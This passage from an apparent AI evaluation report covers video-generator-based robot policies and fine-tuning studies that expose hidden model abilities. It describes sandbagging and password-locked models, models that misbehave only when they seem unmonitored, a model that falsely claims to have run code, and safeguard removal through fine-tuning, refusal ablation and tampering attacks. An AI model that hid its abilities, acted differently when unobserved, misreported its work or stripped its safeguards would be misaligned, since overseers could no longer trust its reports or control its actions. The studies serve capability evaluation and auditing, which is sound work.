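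A video generator has already been trained extensively to predict video. Inverse dynamics, inferring the commands that produce a movement, is simpler to learn because the link between commands and movements stays the same across tasks. Even recordings of random arm movements help. In theory, the robot data therefore only have to teach the model how this particular robot moves, and the generator can supply plans for tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

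Leaving the instruction c out of the inverse dynamics factor amounts to assuming that the video shows everything the instruction specifies. The assumption is reasonable for moving a cup but less so for holding an egg, since a gentle grip and a crushing one can look much the same until the egg breaks.

Pai and colleagues tested the split with mimic-video, their policy built on Cosmos-Predict2. They trained an action decoder on the generator's features, then compared features from predicted video with features from real recordings of an expert doing the task. With the recordings, which a working robot wouldn't have, the decoder succeeded almost every time, even if the generator had no extra training on robot video. With predicted video it did worse, although training the generator on robot video helped. The decoder could evidently turn a correct video into correct movements, so the remaining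 failures came mostly from predicting the wrong video. Ye and colleagues saw the same in DreamZero, which usually carried out the movements it predicted, even bad ones.

### A separate inverse dynamics model

The most direct approach is to generate the video and then work out the robot's commands from it. The robot maker 1X does this with an inverse dynamics model, which compares pairs of frames a short time apart and infers the movement between them. 1X trained the model on 400 hours of robot recordings, including random play and motions that served no purpose.

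Such a model needs only the finished video, so in principle someone could use it with a closed generator, without access to the generator's weights or features. The drawback is that the robot has to wait for the video. The generator behind Video Policy, the system in *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, takes about nine seconds to produce 25 frames on an A100 processor, and a robot that pauses that long between movements can't react in time when an object slips.

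1X also uses its inverse dynamics model to choose between versions of its video generator. It runs the model on each version's videos and measures how far the resulting commands are from the true ones, because a video can look good and still imply the wrong movements. An evaluator could score a generator's potential for robot control in much the same way without owning a robot, but only for robots and tasks for which recordings exist.

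### Reading the generator's features

Video Policy uses features from five layers of Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available video generator, instead of relying on the finished pixels. A small added network condenses these features into one vector for the action head. The researchers trained the system on RoboCasa, a simulator benchmark of 24 household tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 63 percent of 1,200 attempts, 50 per task. The best rival in their comparison reached 57 percent with 3,000 automatically generated demonstrations per task.

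The same study tried three ways of training the system:

| Training | Success, percent |
|---|---|
| Generator on robot video, then the head on a frozen generator | 63 |
| Generator and head together | 57 |
| Head only, on the original generator | 9 |

An evaluator who attached an action head to the generator as released would have found roughly the 9 percent figure, a serious underestimate. The generator lacked training on video of robots doing the tasks, and that video didn't need to include motor commands. This fits the result from Pai and colleagues. The original generator's features may have been perfectly readable, but it had little basis for predicting what a robot arm would do in a simulated kitchen. The increase from 57 to 63 percent is less informative, because the two-stage version had twice as many training steps.

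Training the generator took about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs. A small company could afford this, though training the action head alone would take much less compute.

The team then trained the head on only half of the 24 tasks, while the generator still had video of all of them. The policy succeeded at some of the tasks for which the head had no demonstrations, whereas a standard policy trained on the same half had very little success. This supports the idea that the head is mainly a translator. But the transfer was uneven. Success at opening double doors fell from 96 percent when the head had trained on every task to 8 percent when it had trained on half.

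Pai and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison between video and image-text pretraining. They attached the same design of action decoder to Cosmos-Predict2 and to PaliGemma, a slightly larger VLM, and trained both systems on the same robot data. These are the success rates in percent:

| Test | Video backbone | VLM backbone |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 46.9 | 35.4 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 94.2 | 79.2 |
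| LIBERO Object | 96.8 | 94.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 90.6 | 84.4 |

The video backbone outperformed the VLM backbone on every test. On SimplerEnv, assuming the benchmark's usual 24 attempts per task, the gap is about 11 attempts out of 96, so chance could explain some of it. On LIBERO, the video-based decoder matched the VLM-based decoder's best score with a tenth of the demonstrations. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77 percent of the time.

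The tenfold saving applies only to recordings with motor commands, not to the robot video that the generator had already trained on. The best VLA in the paper's LIBERO comparison, which had trained on a large outside collection of robot data, averaged 96.9 percent, ahead of mimic-video's 93.9. Plenty of robot data can apparently make up for a less suitable backbone. The experiment also compares two kinds of pretraining, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining itself contributes.

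On a real two-armed robot, the policy built on a video generator scored 72 percent on packing and 93 percent on handover, as reported earlier. A smaller policy with the same single camera but no video generator scored 11 and 30 percent. Adding cameras on the robot's wrists raised the smaller policy's scores to 42.6 and 74.1 percent. Camera placement thus mattered about as much to that policy as anything in its training, which shows how much these scores depend on the whole setup.

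FLUX-mimic applies the design of mimic-video to a much larger generator. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic*, the backbone, FLUX 3, was trained on tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling things. In the company's own tests, with 20 trials per model, an action decoder on a completely frozen FLUX 3 outperformed earlier VLAs, and fine-tuning the backbone as well improved it further. Attaching a head to a frozen generator had failed with Stable Video Diffusion. The most likely reason it worked here is that Black Forest Labs included robot video in pretraining. As more developers do that, attaching a head to the released model will become a better test of what the model can do after full adaptation.

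The quality of a generator's video does not fully predict the quality of its features. Pai and colleagues varied how much of the video the generator completed before the decoder read its features. In SimplerEnv, they got the best average result by reading the features at the very start, when the future frames were still pure noise. Finishing the video made results worse, probably because it introduced errors that were absent from the decoder's training data. Black Forest Labs likewise distinguishes a model's knowledge of the world from the accessibility of that knowledge, which is the "ease of extraction" from the debate over probes. Its training method, Self-Flow, is meant to improve both, and in the company's experiments it halved the number of training steps that a policy needed to reach a given success rate.

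### Generating video and actions together

DreamZero produces video and commands in a single process. Its backbone is Wan2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion weights. Ye and colleagues added only three small parts: an encoder for joint positions, an encoder for actions and a decoder for actions. But they retrained all the main layers of the generator, after finding that LoRA gave worse results.

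The training method is the flow matching described earlier for VLAs, applied to video and actions at once. Let z₁ be a compressed clip of real video, a₁ the commands that went with it, and z₀ and a₀ random noise. The network u receives z_t and a_t, which mix the data and the noise in the same proportion t. Leaving out a weighting factor, it minimises

L = E ‖ u([z_t, a_t]; C, c, q) − [z₁ − z₀, a₁ − a₀] ‖²

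where C is the preceding video and E is the average over the training examples. In this formula the commands are just a few more numbers alongside the pixels, and the network has to make the two agree.

DreamZero generates 1.6 seconds of video and 48 commands at a time. While the robot moves, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real camera images so that prediction errors don't accumulate. A simple version took 5.7 seconds to produce each 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds on two NVIDIA GB200 processors, partly by using one generation step instead of four. Using a single step lowered the score on a table-clearing task from 83 to 74 percent with special training, and to 52 percent without it.

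The robot data were about 500 hours of recordings of remote-controlled robots in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Most of the scores measure task progress, with credit for partly finished tasks. Across 80 attempts at tasks the recordings covered, in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects, DreamZero averaged 62.2 percent. The best VLA, which had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before training on the same 500 hours, averaged 27.4 percent. On ten tasks missing from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5 percent and the best VLA averaged 16.3 percent.

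Full success is much rarer. Ye and colleagues also trained a version of DreamZero on DROID, a public collection of recordings from a single-armed robot, and gave it two attempts at each of 20 tasks whose verbs did not occur in the data. It succeeded in nine of the 40 attempts (22.5 percent), while two VLAs succeeded in five (12.5 percent) and three (7.5 percent). The VLAs earned much of their partial credit by reaching for an object regardless of the instruction.

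A smaller experiment gives some evidence on whether better generators make better robots. With the same 500 hours of data and a shorter training run, a policy built on a 5-billion-weight version of the generator made 21 percent progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, and one built on the 14-billion version made 50 percent. The smaller generator more often generated things that weren't there, and the robot acted on them. VLAs of both sizes scored zero, which may not reflect what they can do, because VLAs do well on similar tasks elsewhere. Ye and colleagues think that VLAs need many repeated demonstrations of each task, which this varied collection lacked. The team may also have tuned the VLAs less because they were less interested in that design.

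### Moving to another robot

A policy that works on only one robot would have limited use for most people, including attackers. Ye and colleagues took DreamZero, already trained on the 500 hours from the AgiBot G1 robot, and trained it further on 55 recordings from a different robot, YAM. The recordings covered 11 tasks and totaled about 30 minutes. YAM then followed instructions about objects that did not appear in its recordings, such as pumpkins, teddy bears and cup noodles.

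The discussion of this result gives examples rather than a success rate, so it shows that the transfer can work but not how reliably. Both robots have two arms with the same simple type of gripper, which must have made the transfer easier. The 30 minutes were also only the last part of the adaptation, which included the 500 hours as well. But because the team has released DreamZero's weights, the next person to adapt it doesn't have to repeat those 500 hours.

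DreamZero could also learn from video without any motor commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the missing tasks raised average progress on them from 38.3 to 54.3 percent, and adding 20 minutes of another robot doing them raised it to 55.4 percent. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so either gain could be partly luck. If the gain from human video is real, it matters a good deal, because anyone can film a person doing a task without a robot.

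Runway, a company that sells video generation tools, makes a similar claim for Praxis-1, its own WAM. It reports that a legged robot from Noble Machines learned to handle warehouse planks from 30 minutes of examples and then cleared an untidy pile in six out of ten attempts (O'Shei, 2026, *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*). The evidence is thin, since it comes from only ten attempts by a partner of the developer, but it does include a success rate.

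### Web video and robot video

If the generator supplies most of the skill, ordinary web video might replace much of the robot data. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares two models that the company pretrained, one on web video and the other on video of remote-controlled robots. The company fine-tuned both as policies and measured how far from the target they placed an object. Over 93 pairs of attempts, the average error was 16.1 centimetres with web video and 16.0 with robot video.

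Runway reported this result itself. Missing by 16 centimetres would be a failure in most handling tasks, so the two models may have matched partly because neither was very good. Runway also reports that the error fell as it added more third-person video, which is better evidence that general video teaches something useful. Both models were fine-tuned, so neither result suggests that web video can replace the fine-tuning.

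Training on action data still helps, even when the data comes from other domains. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes two policies built from its Cosmos 3 model with the same recipe, data and computing power. The policy that started from the base model succeeded in 28.1 percent of attempts on RoboLab, a simulated robot benchmark. The other started from a version that had also trained on action data from several domains, and it succeeded in 36.8 percent. NVIDIA presents this as evidence for its architecture, but the difference between the two policies was their earlier training, so the 8.7-point gain more plausibly shows the value of the action data.

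### What happens to the video model

VLMs often lose the ability to answer questions when they learn to control a robot. Video generators seem to retain their original abilities better. Black Forest Labs added action prediction to a large training run of FLUX 3 and had people rate the model's videos. The ratings fell by up to 10 percent at first but recovered after 3,500 training steps. The company added actions to the existing training rather than replacing it, so its method resembles the co-training that protected some VLMs. NVIDIA also says the policies it builds from Cosmos 3 can still generate video.

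Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Video Prediction Policy 2* that simply adding action components to a video model can badly damage its ability to generalise, and that existing WAMs frequently predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings. This need not contradict the FLUX 3 result. People who rate ordinary videos judge whether they look right, and a model could keep producing videos that look right while getting worse at predicting how a robot should open an unfamiliar jar.

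They partly blame the generators, whose developers did not optimise them for handling objects. To address this, they continue the generator's training on a large collection of object-handling videos with detailed captions, then train it to produce its visual plan in a single step. They add the action module last, as a partly separate network that learns inverse dynamics. Their 14-billion-weight model followed instructions in its predicted videos 11 percentage points more often than a Cosmos 3 model with 64 billion weights. On a real two-armed robot, it beat the strongest competing policy by 18.5 points on tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

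A large generator that makes beautiful videos may be a worse starting point for a robot policy than a smaller one trained on videos of people using their hands. Scores for general video quality could miss this difference, but a test of whether the video shows the right movement should catch more of it.

Predicting the right video is hard even in simple scenes. Video Policy was trained on 200 real-robot demonstrations of each of five tasks and had ten attempts per task in each test. With familiar objects in new positions, it picked up an object and placed it in a container in all ten attempts, but stacked one cup in another in only three. Many of the failures began with an impossible video, in which the cup never came to stand upright. Changing the colour of the table reduced its success at dropping a sweet into a cup from eight attempts out of ten to two.

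DreamZero has trouble with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key in a lock. Its visual memory lasts about six seconds, so it can't follow a long procedure without something else to keep track of the steps.

### Scores on RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is the version of NVIDIA's benchmark that most WAM developers now report. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (September 2026) introduced an open-weight WAM with 7 billion parameters, made by training FLUX 3 on video and actions together. Runway released the weights of Praxis-1 in November. The scores below come from these two companies, which took the other models' scores from NVIDIA's leaderboard.

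| Model | Type | Weights, billions | Success, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27 | 46.2 |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 | 42.9 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | WAM | 16 | 36.8 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 | 28.0 |
| DreamZero | WAM | 14 | 25.7 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | WAM | 4 | 22.9 |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 | 7.2 |

Praxis-1's score in Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) is based on 1,200 attempts, so chance could move it by almost three points in either direction. The model's lead over FLUX 3 Action is therefore not very secure, but both models lead π0.5, the best open VLA, by too much for chance to explain.

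The table is not a controlled comparison of video and image-text pretraining, because the models also differ in size, robot data and tuning. DreamZero beat π0.5 on real robots in its developers' tests but scores slightly lower than π0.5 here. Size is a poor guide to performance too, since FLUX 3 Action has half as many weights as DreamZero and succeeds far more often. The comparison by Pai and colleagues is much better evidence that video pretraining helps, because it matches the decoders and data.

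The table does show that WAMs are quickly becoming practical. A version of FLUX 3 Action that scores 42.2 percent needs about 0.05 seconds of computing on one B200 for each second of robot movement, which removes most of the slowness that made the first WAMs awkward to use. Runway has published code for fine-tuning Praxis-1, including with LoRA, under a licence that allows commercial use.

Even the best of these models fails more than half the time on RoboLab, but such a low score is only weak evidence that a model could not learn one specific dangerous task. RoboLab measures how well one policy handles a wide range of everyday instructions, while someone with a particular task in mind can collect demonstrations of it and train for that alone. Runway reports that Praxis-1, whose training data had not included Google's RT-1 robot, succeeded in 80.0 percent of SimplerEnv attempts after fine-tuning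 for that robot, compared with 52.4 percent for the robot's original policy.

### Actions in, video out

Engineers can also run the conversion in the opposite direction. An action-conditioned world model takes the current camera image and a series of motor commands, and generates the video that should follow:

p(v | h, a)

where v, h and a have the same meanings as before. A WAM works out which commands would produce a desired future, and a world model works out which future the commands would produce. This makes it a simulator. The policy chooses an action, the world model draws the result, the policy responds to the new image, and the loop continues without any real robot moving.

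Conventional simulators require someone to build each scene by hand and specify how every object behaves. They simulate cloth, liquids and soft objects poorly. A video generator can start from a single photograph, and its training data included many examples of cloth and liquids.

In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Eager Leavitt and colleagues (2026) tested such a simulator at Runway. They made it by fine-tuning a variant of the company's Gen-4.5 video generator on robot data. They took eight VLAs already tested on a real robot arm and ran them in the simulator from the same starting images, for 1,450 attempts in total. About ten people rated each simulated attempt for progress towards its goal. Across the eight VLAs, the average simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.95.

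The people who rated the videos correctly identified the best and the worst policy and made only small mistakes in ordering the other six. This is good evidence that the simulator can rank policies. But with only eight policies, a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.74 and 0.99. All the tests used one type of robot arm at a table.

Simulator scores can also be very inaccurate even when they correlate highly with real results. If every policy succeeded twice as often in the simulator as in reality, the correlation would still be 1. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they tested ranking, not absolute success. Ranking is usually enough for a company choosing between two policies, but an evaluator deciding whether a model is above a capability threshold needs accurate absolute scores.

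*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, by a different team, reports a similar result with less human labour. Its system, WorldArena, replaces human raters with a VLM that follows written marking instructions. Over 4,188 simulated attempts by eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard of real results. The VLM is also meant to keep errors in the simulated video from affecting the marks, since the video model builds each new frame on the last and a small mistake can grow.

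These simulators are particularly weak at modeling contact between objects. *WorldGym*, another such simulator, reproduces the robot's own movements faithfully and preserves the ranking of policies, but its developers found realistic interaction with objects much harder to generate. For example, a simulated bottle might rise with a gripper that closed beside it rather than around it. An evaluator could then credit a policy with a skill it lacks, or miss a skill it has if the simulated bottle slips when a real one would not.

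Some developers now design these capabilities into a model from the start instead of adding them through adaptation. NVIDIA designed Cosmos 3 to accept and produce text, images, video, sound and actions in almost any combination, so that one family of models can serve as a VLM, a video generator, a simulator or a WAM. NVIDIA can therefore test robot control before release, just as OpenAI can now test computer use in its main models.

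## What fine-tuning studies show about abilities that ordinary tests miss

Other researchers keep a language model's types of input and output the same and measure how much more it can do after some further training. Most of the evidence that ordinary tests underestimate models comes from this work, so it matters how much of that evidence still holds once someone adds a camera or a robot arm.

### What enhancements are worth in computing power

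Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed what they call post-training enhancements. These are methods that improve a model after its original training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it write many answers and picking the best. A gain of five points on one test may be worth more than ten on another, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

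CEG = F′ / F

F is the computing power used to train the model. F′ is the computing power the same kind of model would have needed to reach the improved score without the enhancement.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the tools helped more on those questions than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching the model to use them took about 0.1 percent as much computing power as its original training.

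Most of the enhancements improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Fine-tuning it for 0.01 percent of that would cost $5,000, so many more people could afford to improve a leading model than to build one.

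Davidson and colleagues drew these rough figures from other teams' published results, without running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The costs leave out human labour. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with little besides sums, while more pretraining helps with almost everything.

### Hiding an ability to see whether training finds it

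Evaluators need to know how reliably fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has. This is hard to check because they normally don't know how much ability is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

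The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and using 512 demonstrations instead of four helped little. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

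The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model's score often stayed far below its score with the password, no matter how many it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Fine-tuning also recovered abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password.

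Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations recovered most of the locked model's ability to write and criticise code. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model so rarely got a problem right that there was little to reward. It recovered nothing when a model had been locked to produce random text.

An ability hidden by a little fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch with the password in their training data. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but still few.

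Hofstätter and colleagues later built models that were harder to unlock. Prompting still recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. A model might also resist training meant to reveal its abilities, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training.

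### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported training the larger gpt-oss model, which the company was about to release, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They called the method malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from OpenAI's threshold there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

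The study compared its fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues combined the removal of refusals described earlier with training on web browsing and specialist material. The table compares the result with human expert scores from their paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Where the table gives two expert scores, the higher one is a stricter standard.

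| Test | Expert score, percent | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | about 20 | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63 and 80 | between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 42 and 54 | below both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4 | below |

The model did well on written knowledge but worse at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the team had added training data specifically for that skill.

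The fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on the know-how test and lost to it on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but it had a clear lead only on the unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was already ahead before the extra training. SecureBio, which also tested ChatGPT agent, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

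OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. The developers of the filtered protein models left the data out entirely, which evidently reduced ability much more than halving it did.

The team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, with access to a terminal and a browser. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and no model broke into any of them without hints.

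Wallace and colleagues suggest why the training helped so little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model didn't try the browser in 74 percent of attempts, and the browser helped in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on that kind of work.

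Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four points. Repeated attempts would help more. The team estimates that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges at least once if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker looking for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

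OpenAI released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below High, and Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out during the tests, also helped the case for release, because they were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer added much to what was already public.

### METR's review

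The outside experts OpenAI asked to check the method included METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a similar experiment on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Some of METR's recommendations changed the experiment. METR paid particular attention to the test on published protocols, because o3 was already close to the High threshold and had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of the protocols test had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all of them. OpenAI also added training data that was closer to the test. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and eight of the 17 overall.

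OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain the reasoning behind them. The fine-tuned model scored below certain experts, but without this information outsiders can't check whether those scores put it below High.

METR's review did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, and METR removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change.

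METR also notes that the threat model left out the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for honest reasons and publish the new weights, which somebody else could then train further. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had to pay for all the additional training. In robotics, people already build on training that others have done when they adapt DreamZero's public weights.

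### Whether fine-tuning tests predict other attacks

Evaluators have to worry about attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether fine-tuning a model gives a cautious estimate of what other attacks could get out of it.

They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Counting versions saved at different stages of training, and one that another team had published, this gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal signals. These are some of the scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would give 25 percent:

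| Model | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

ELM appears to succeed completely in the first column and fail completely in the last. Testing it only with prompts would have found less than a third of the knowledge that tampering recovered. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. So few examples are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the questions, which means the model had probably kept the knowledge. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

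The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed an attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

A fine-tuning test usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompting can achieve, but the five exceptions show that this is not guaranteed. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to break the refusals of nine other models. All of these models came from one text model with 8 billion weights, and every attack on the unlearned models aimed to improve answers to the same multiple-choice test.

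### The gap between refusing and knowing

For ordinary chat models, the difference between the released form and the form without safeguards grows with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured it in Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and in the smaller Qwen-2.5 family. Their measure is

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

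Accuracy is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. To measure accuracy separately from compliance, the team counted whichever of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if it would otherwise have refused. The safety gap is the difference in this measure before and after someone removes the safeguards.

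In the Llama-3 family, accuracy rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them did raise compliance, from less than 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. If compliance reached 95 percent in both the smallest and largest models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the original models, whatever their size, this product stayed below 0.05. A test of the released models would therefore have missed almost all of the increase with model size.

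Fine-tuning models to remove their safeguards lowered the quality of their answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which removes the internal signal for refusal without any training, caused almost no loss in quality.

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as well as it answers the exam questions, which are mostly harmless. If it is worse at answering dangerous requests, the measure is too high. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the team's summary of the work, adds that the software is for chat models and may need changes for models with other uses.

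### Using small amounts of training to find what is already there

Revealing an ability a model already has takes much less training than teaching it a new one, so the amount of training needed is a clue to which happened. According to *Bits That Count*, the information in a single example can sometimes reveal a large part of an existing ability.

In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between an untrained-for-the-task language model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of weights closed 95 percent of it. Because so few weights can't store much new knowledge, most of the improvement must come from what the model had already learned.

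Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this into a possible auditing method. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of an unwanted behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. The result is

R = score with a share of the weights trained / score with all of them trained

A model that already tends towards the behaviour should get close to 1 with fewer trainable weights. Any model learns the behaviour if too many weights are trainable, and none does if too few are.

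One team built five small models, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions suggested that nobody was checking its answers. One model, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. None of ten standard attacks distinguished these models from well-behaved controls, but training 5 percent of the weights did so for all five behaviours. The method also worked on seven models that another team had built, even with training examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour.

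It also detected a behaviour that occurs naturally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had needed a huge search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5 percent of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two that the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues don't know how often the method gives false alarms or misses something, and an auditor has to guess which behaviour to look for. The method also detects tendencies, meaning how readily a model misbehaves. All of these models were able to misbehave, so Kane and colleagues have not shown that the method can find a dangerous skill.

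### What carries over to a new modality

All of these studies used language models that took in text and wrote text. Two of their conclusions hold for new modalities as well.

Prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. This matters more when the model needs a new type of output, because prompting may then give no score at all. Testing an adapted model also gives only a lower bound. For example, testing the original Stable Video Diffusion with an action head missed most of what the system could do after the generator was trained on robot video.

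Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can reveal a great deal about a model's abilities. With only one demonstration per task, the mimic-video policy succeeded in most of its attempts on a simulated benchmark, although its generator had already been trained on a lot of robot video.

The number of examples needed to unlock a password-locked model doesn't show how many a model needs when it is adapted to a new modality. A password-locked model already has the ability and a way to show it, so a single example only has to prompt the model to use it. The policies in the emoji experiment, by contrast, trained on 500 demonstrations to learn one simple movement. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their method may provide little evidence about what tools or further training could add to a model.

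New abilities also generalize less well than existing ones that fine-tuning unlocks. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, but the robot policy π0.5 almost always failed when testers changed the goals of familiar tasks. Reinforcement learning won't help at first if a vision-language model produces meaningless motor codes, for the same reason it failed on the model locked to produce random text.

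The cost estimates from 2023 don't apply to robotics either. Without an action head, a model scores zero on a robot task however much computing power is used to train it, so the compute-equivalent gain from adding one has no finite value. The estimates also left out human labour, which in robotics includes hundreds of hours spent steering robots by remote control.

Robot skill is also harder to predict than accuracy on a biology exam. Exam accuracy rises steadily with a language model's size, and an evaluator can measure it before anyone removes the safeguards. Robot skill did not rise reliably with the size of the vision-language model, and it depended heavily on the design of the action head. Fine-tuning tests gave a cautious estimate of how well other attacks would work on the same exam, but nobody has shown that testing one action head gives a cautious estimate of the skill possible with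 another.

The amount of training needed may also be misleading, because an ability can take a lot of new training and still depend heavily on what the base model learned. DreamZero reports worse results from LoRA than from retraining the video generator's main layers. By the logic of the studies on limited training, that would suggest the model was learning something new. Yet pretraining gave other robot policies a large advantage over the same networks trained from random weights.

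In OpenAI's tests, malicious fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking skill, partly because OpenAI had already trained the model thoroughly on similar work. Developers rarely do that for a modality their model lacks, so fine-tuning may have more room to improve the model there. OpenAI's result is therefore less reassuring about new modalities than about text.

Gpt-oss cannot take images, so Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 questions in SecureBio's virology test that didn't require them. OpenAI cites the text-only design as a limit on the model's usefulness for laboratory work that requires visual information. But the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could probably connect an image encoder to the model by training a small projector. OpenAI didn't test how useful gpt-oss would be for laboratory work if it could process images.

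## Which of the new abilities could cause serious harm

A new ability is dangerous when it supplies something that a person planning harm lacks and can't easily get elsewhere. An image encoder might make gpt-oss more useful in a laboratory, but that person would still need materials, equipment and a place to work. The table shows the results of this test for the conversions described so far.

| What the model gains | Harm it could make possible | What else the user needs | What already exists |
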